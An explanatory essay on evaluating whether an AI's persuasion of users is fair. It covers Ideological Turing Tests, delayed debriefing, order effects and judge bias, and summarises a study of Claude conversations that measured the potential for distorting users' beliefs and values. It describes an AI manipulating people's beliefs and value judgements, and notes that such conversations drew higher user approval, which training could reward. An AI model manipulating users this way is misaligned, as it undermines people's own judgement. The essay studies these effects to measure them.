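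These reference sets record what people think, which may differ from what they can defend. A popular view may rest on a factual mistake, while a careful view known mainly to specialists may not appear. Evaluators can remove views that depend on a false claim and ask experts to add missing views, but coverage will then depend partly on which experts they ask.

### Whether users can state the other side's case

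A reader can get an answer that covers every view and still not understand any of them. Evaluators can test understanding with an Ideological Turing Test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011. A person passes if she can describe an opposing view so well that its supporters mistake her for one of them. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to pass this test, and evaluators could also give it to Claude's users.

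For example, people who think the Seattle strike failed could talk with an AI about it, then write the best case that it succeeded. People who believe it succeeded would read these statements, mixed with some written by fellow believers, and say which they accept as a fair account of their view. Suppose they accept 80% of the statements by fellow believers, 60% of those by people who discussed the strike with the AI, and 45% of those by a control group that discussed something else. The AI would have closed 15 points of the 35-point gap between the control group and the believers.

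Skilled writers would do better on this test whatever they had learned, but random assignment should balance writing skill between the groups. It is harder to tell understanding from memory, because a participant might repeat the AI's best sentences. Evaluators could reduce this problem by running the test a week later and asking follow-up questions. Even then, a good result would not rule out manipulation, because a person may be able to explain a view perfectly after an AI has frightened her out of holding it.

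### Whether people stand by the change

People may later approve of how an AI influenced them, or regret it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They treat distorted beliefs about reality separately from distorted value judgements. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If an AI convinces her that the forest is degraded scrubland when it contains endangered species, she has a false belief. If it pressures her into thinking that economic needs should outweigh protecting the forest, against her own deeper values, her value judgement is inauthentic. Evaluators can detect the false belief only if they know what is in the forest. For the value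 judgement, they need to know what she cares about, but not whether economic needs should outweigh protecting the forest.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for distortion. Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential in conversations from "none" to "severe". For value judgements, "none" meant the AI helped the user clarify her own values, while "severe" meant she systematically left moral judgements to it. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rating.

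Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe potential for distorted value judgements was rarer. The researchers also looked for evidence that distortion had actually occurred, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found such evidence for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and for distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270), but found none for value judgements.

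Sharma and colleagues are right not to conclude that Claude never distorted anyone's values. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later said things like "it wasn't me". A person can easily recognise that a message does not sound like her, but she may find it much harder to notice that her values have changed, because she would judge the change by her new values.

Users' approval at the time of a conversation is a poor substitute for their judgment on reflection. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Training an AI to earn such ratings might make the problem worse.

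Evaluators could test this more directly by telling people, some weeks later, what the AI had been trying to achieve, which techniques it had used and what it had left out. People would then read the opposing case and say whether they stood by their change of view. Persuasion experiments often end with such an explanation, so evaluators would mainly need to delay it and add another rating. However, the explanation may itself persuade people. When Costello and colleagues corrected an AI's false claims about conspiracy theories, belief in the theories fell below its starting level. To check for this effect, evaluators could give a similar explanation to people whose AI had argued fairly. If both groups abandoned their new views equally often, the explanation would probably be responsible, and evaluators would learn little about the AI.

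### Balanced answers can still move opinion

An AI could meet all of these standards and still change what many people think. Suppose a reader has heard only the evidence that the Seattle strike made later strikes less likely, and her credence that it did is 0.90. A balanced answer gives her three facts on each side. She already knows the three that support her view, but each of the three opposing facts halves her odds. Her odds fall from 9 to 1.125, which is a credence of 0.53. A reader who had heard only the other side would move in the opposite direction.

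The reader's view changed because she learned relevant facts, and an AI could have prevented this only by hiding them. Someone who wants AI to leave public opinion alone might see the change as a failure of the standards, but the standards are meant to identify unfair influence, and fair influence can also change people's views a lot.

The objection is stronger when people's views shift because of how the arguments are presented. An AI might give both sides equal space but always put one of them last. Evaluators can test whether the order matters by randomising it. If support for a wealth tax averaged 55 out of 100 when the case for it came first and 49 when it came second, the order would account for a six-point difference that neither side's arguments could justify.

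### The range of reasonable views needs a judge

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that a coverage score depends on who proposed the views, who judged them defensible, and what happened when those judges disagreed. The other standards also need judges, whose opinions on the disputed question may influence their judgments. An opponent of abortion may see a photograph of a fetus as relevant evidence, while a supporter of abortion rights may see it as a manipulative appeal to guilt.

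*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests letting the reference set differ between groups. Suppose a liberal panel and a conservative panel each list five defensible views. One AI covers four views on each list, while another covers all five on the liberal list and two on the conservative one. The second AI does better on the liberal list but worse on the conservative one. An average would hide this disagreement, so evaluators should report both results. If one AI did better on both lists, evaluators could rank it higher without choosing between the panels.

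To assess manipulation, evaluators could ask judges whether they would accept the same technique from an AI arguing for their own side. A judge who approves of the photograph but objects to equally upsetting pictures of women injured by illegal abortions would have to explain the difference. Some disputes would remain, but people who disagree about abortion can often agree that an AI should not invent a deadline or a quotation. Evaluators can base their firmest findings on such cases.

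### Endorsement can be a product of the influence

An AI that changes someone's mind can also change how she judges that change. Suppose it persuades her that people who distrust chatbots are closed-minded. She may then dismiss later warnings about how it influenced her. If she sincerely endorses the change, her endorsement would be part of the effect that the evaluators wanted to assess.

The philosopher John Christman offers a partial reply in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). He argues that whether a desire is a person's own depends on whether she would have resisted the way it developed if she had paid attention to it. An evaluator who followed this idea would ask about the process as well as the result. Her new opinion would affect her answer to "Would you have agreed to an AI hiding the evidence about the kitchens from you?" much less than her answer to "Are you glad you now think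 the strike failed?"

Evaluators could also ask people before the conversation which kinds of influence they would accept. If someone said an AI should never exploit her guilt and it then did so, it would have gone against her earlier wishes even if she later approved. But earlier views do not always deserve priority. People sometimes learn from experiences they would have refused. For example, someone who grew up in a closed religious community might once have rejected any conversation that questioned its teachings.

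Regret therefore deserves more weight than endorsement. If someone rejects a change in their beliefs after learning how the AI produced it, evaluators have a reason to investigate, even though that person could be mistaken. Endorsement counts for more if the person has heard the opposing case from someone who believes it, has spent time away from the AI, and knows which techniques it used.
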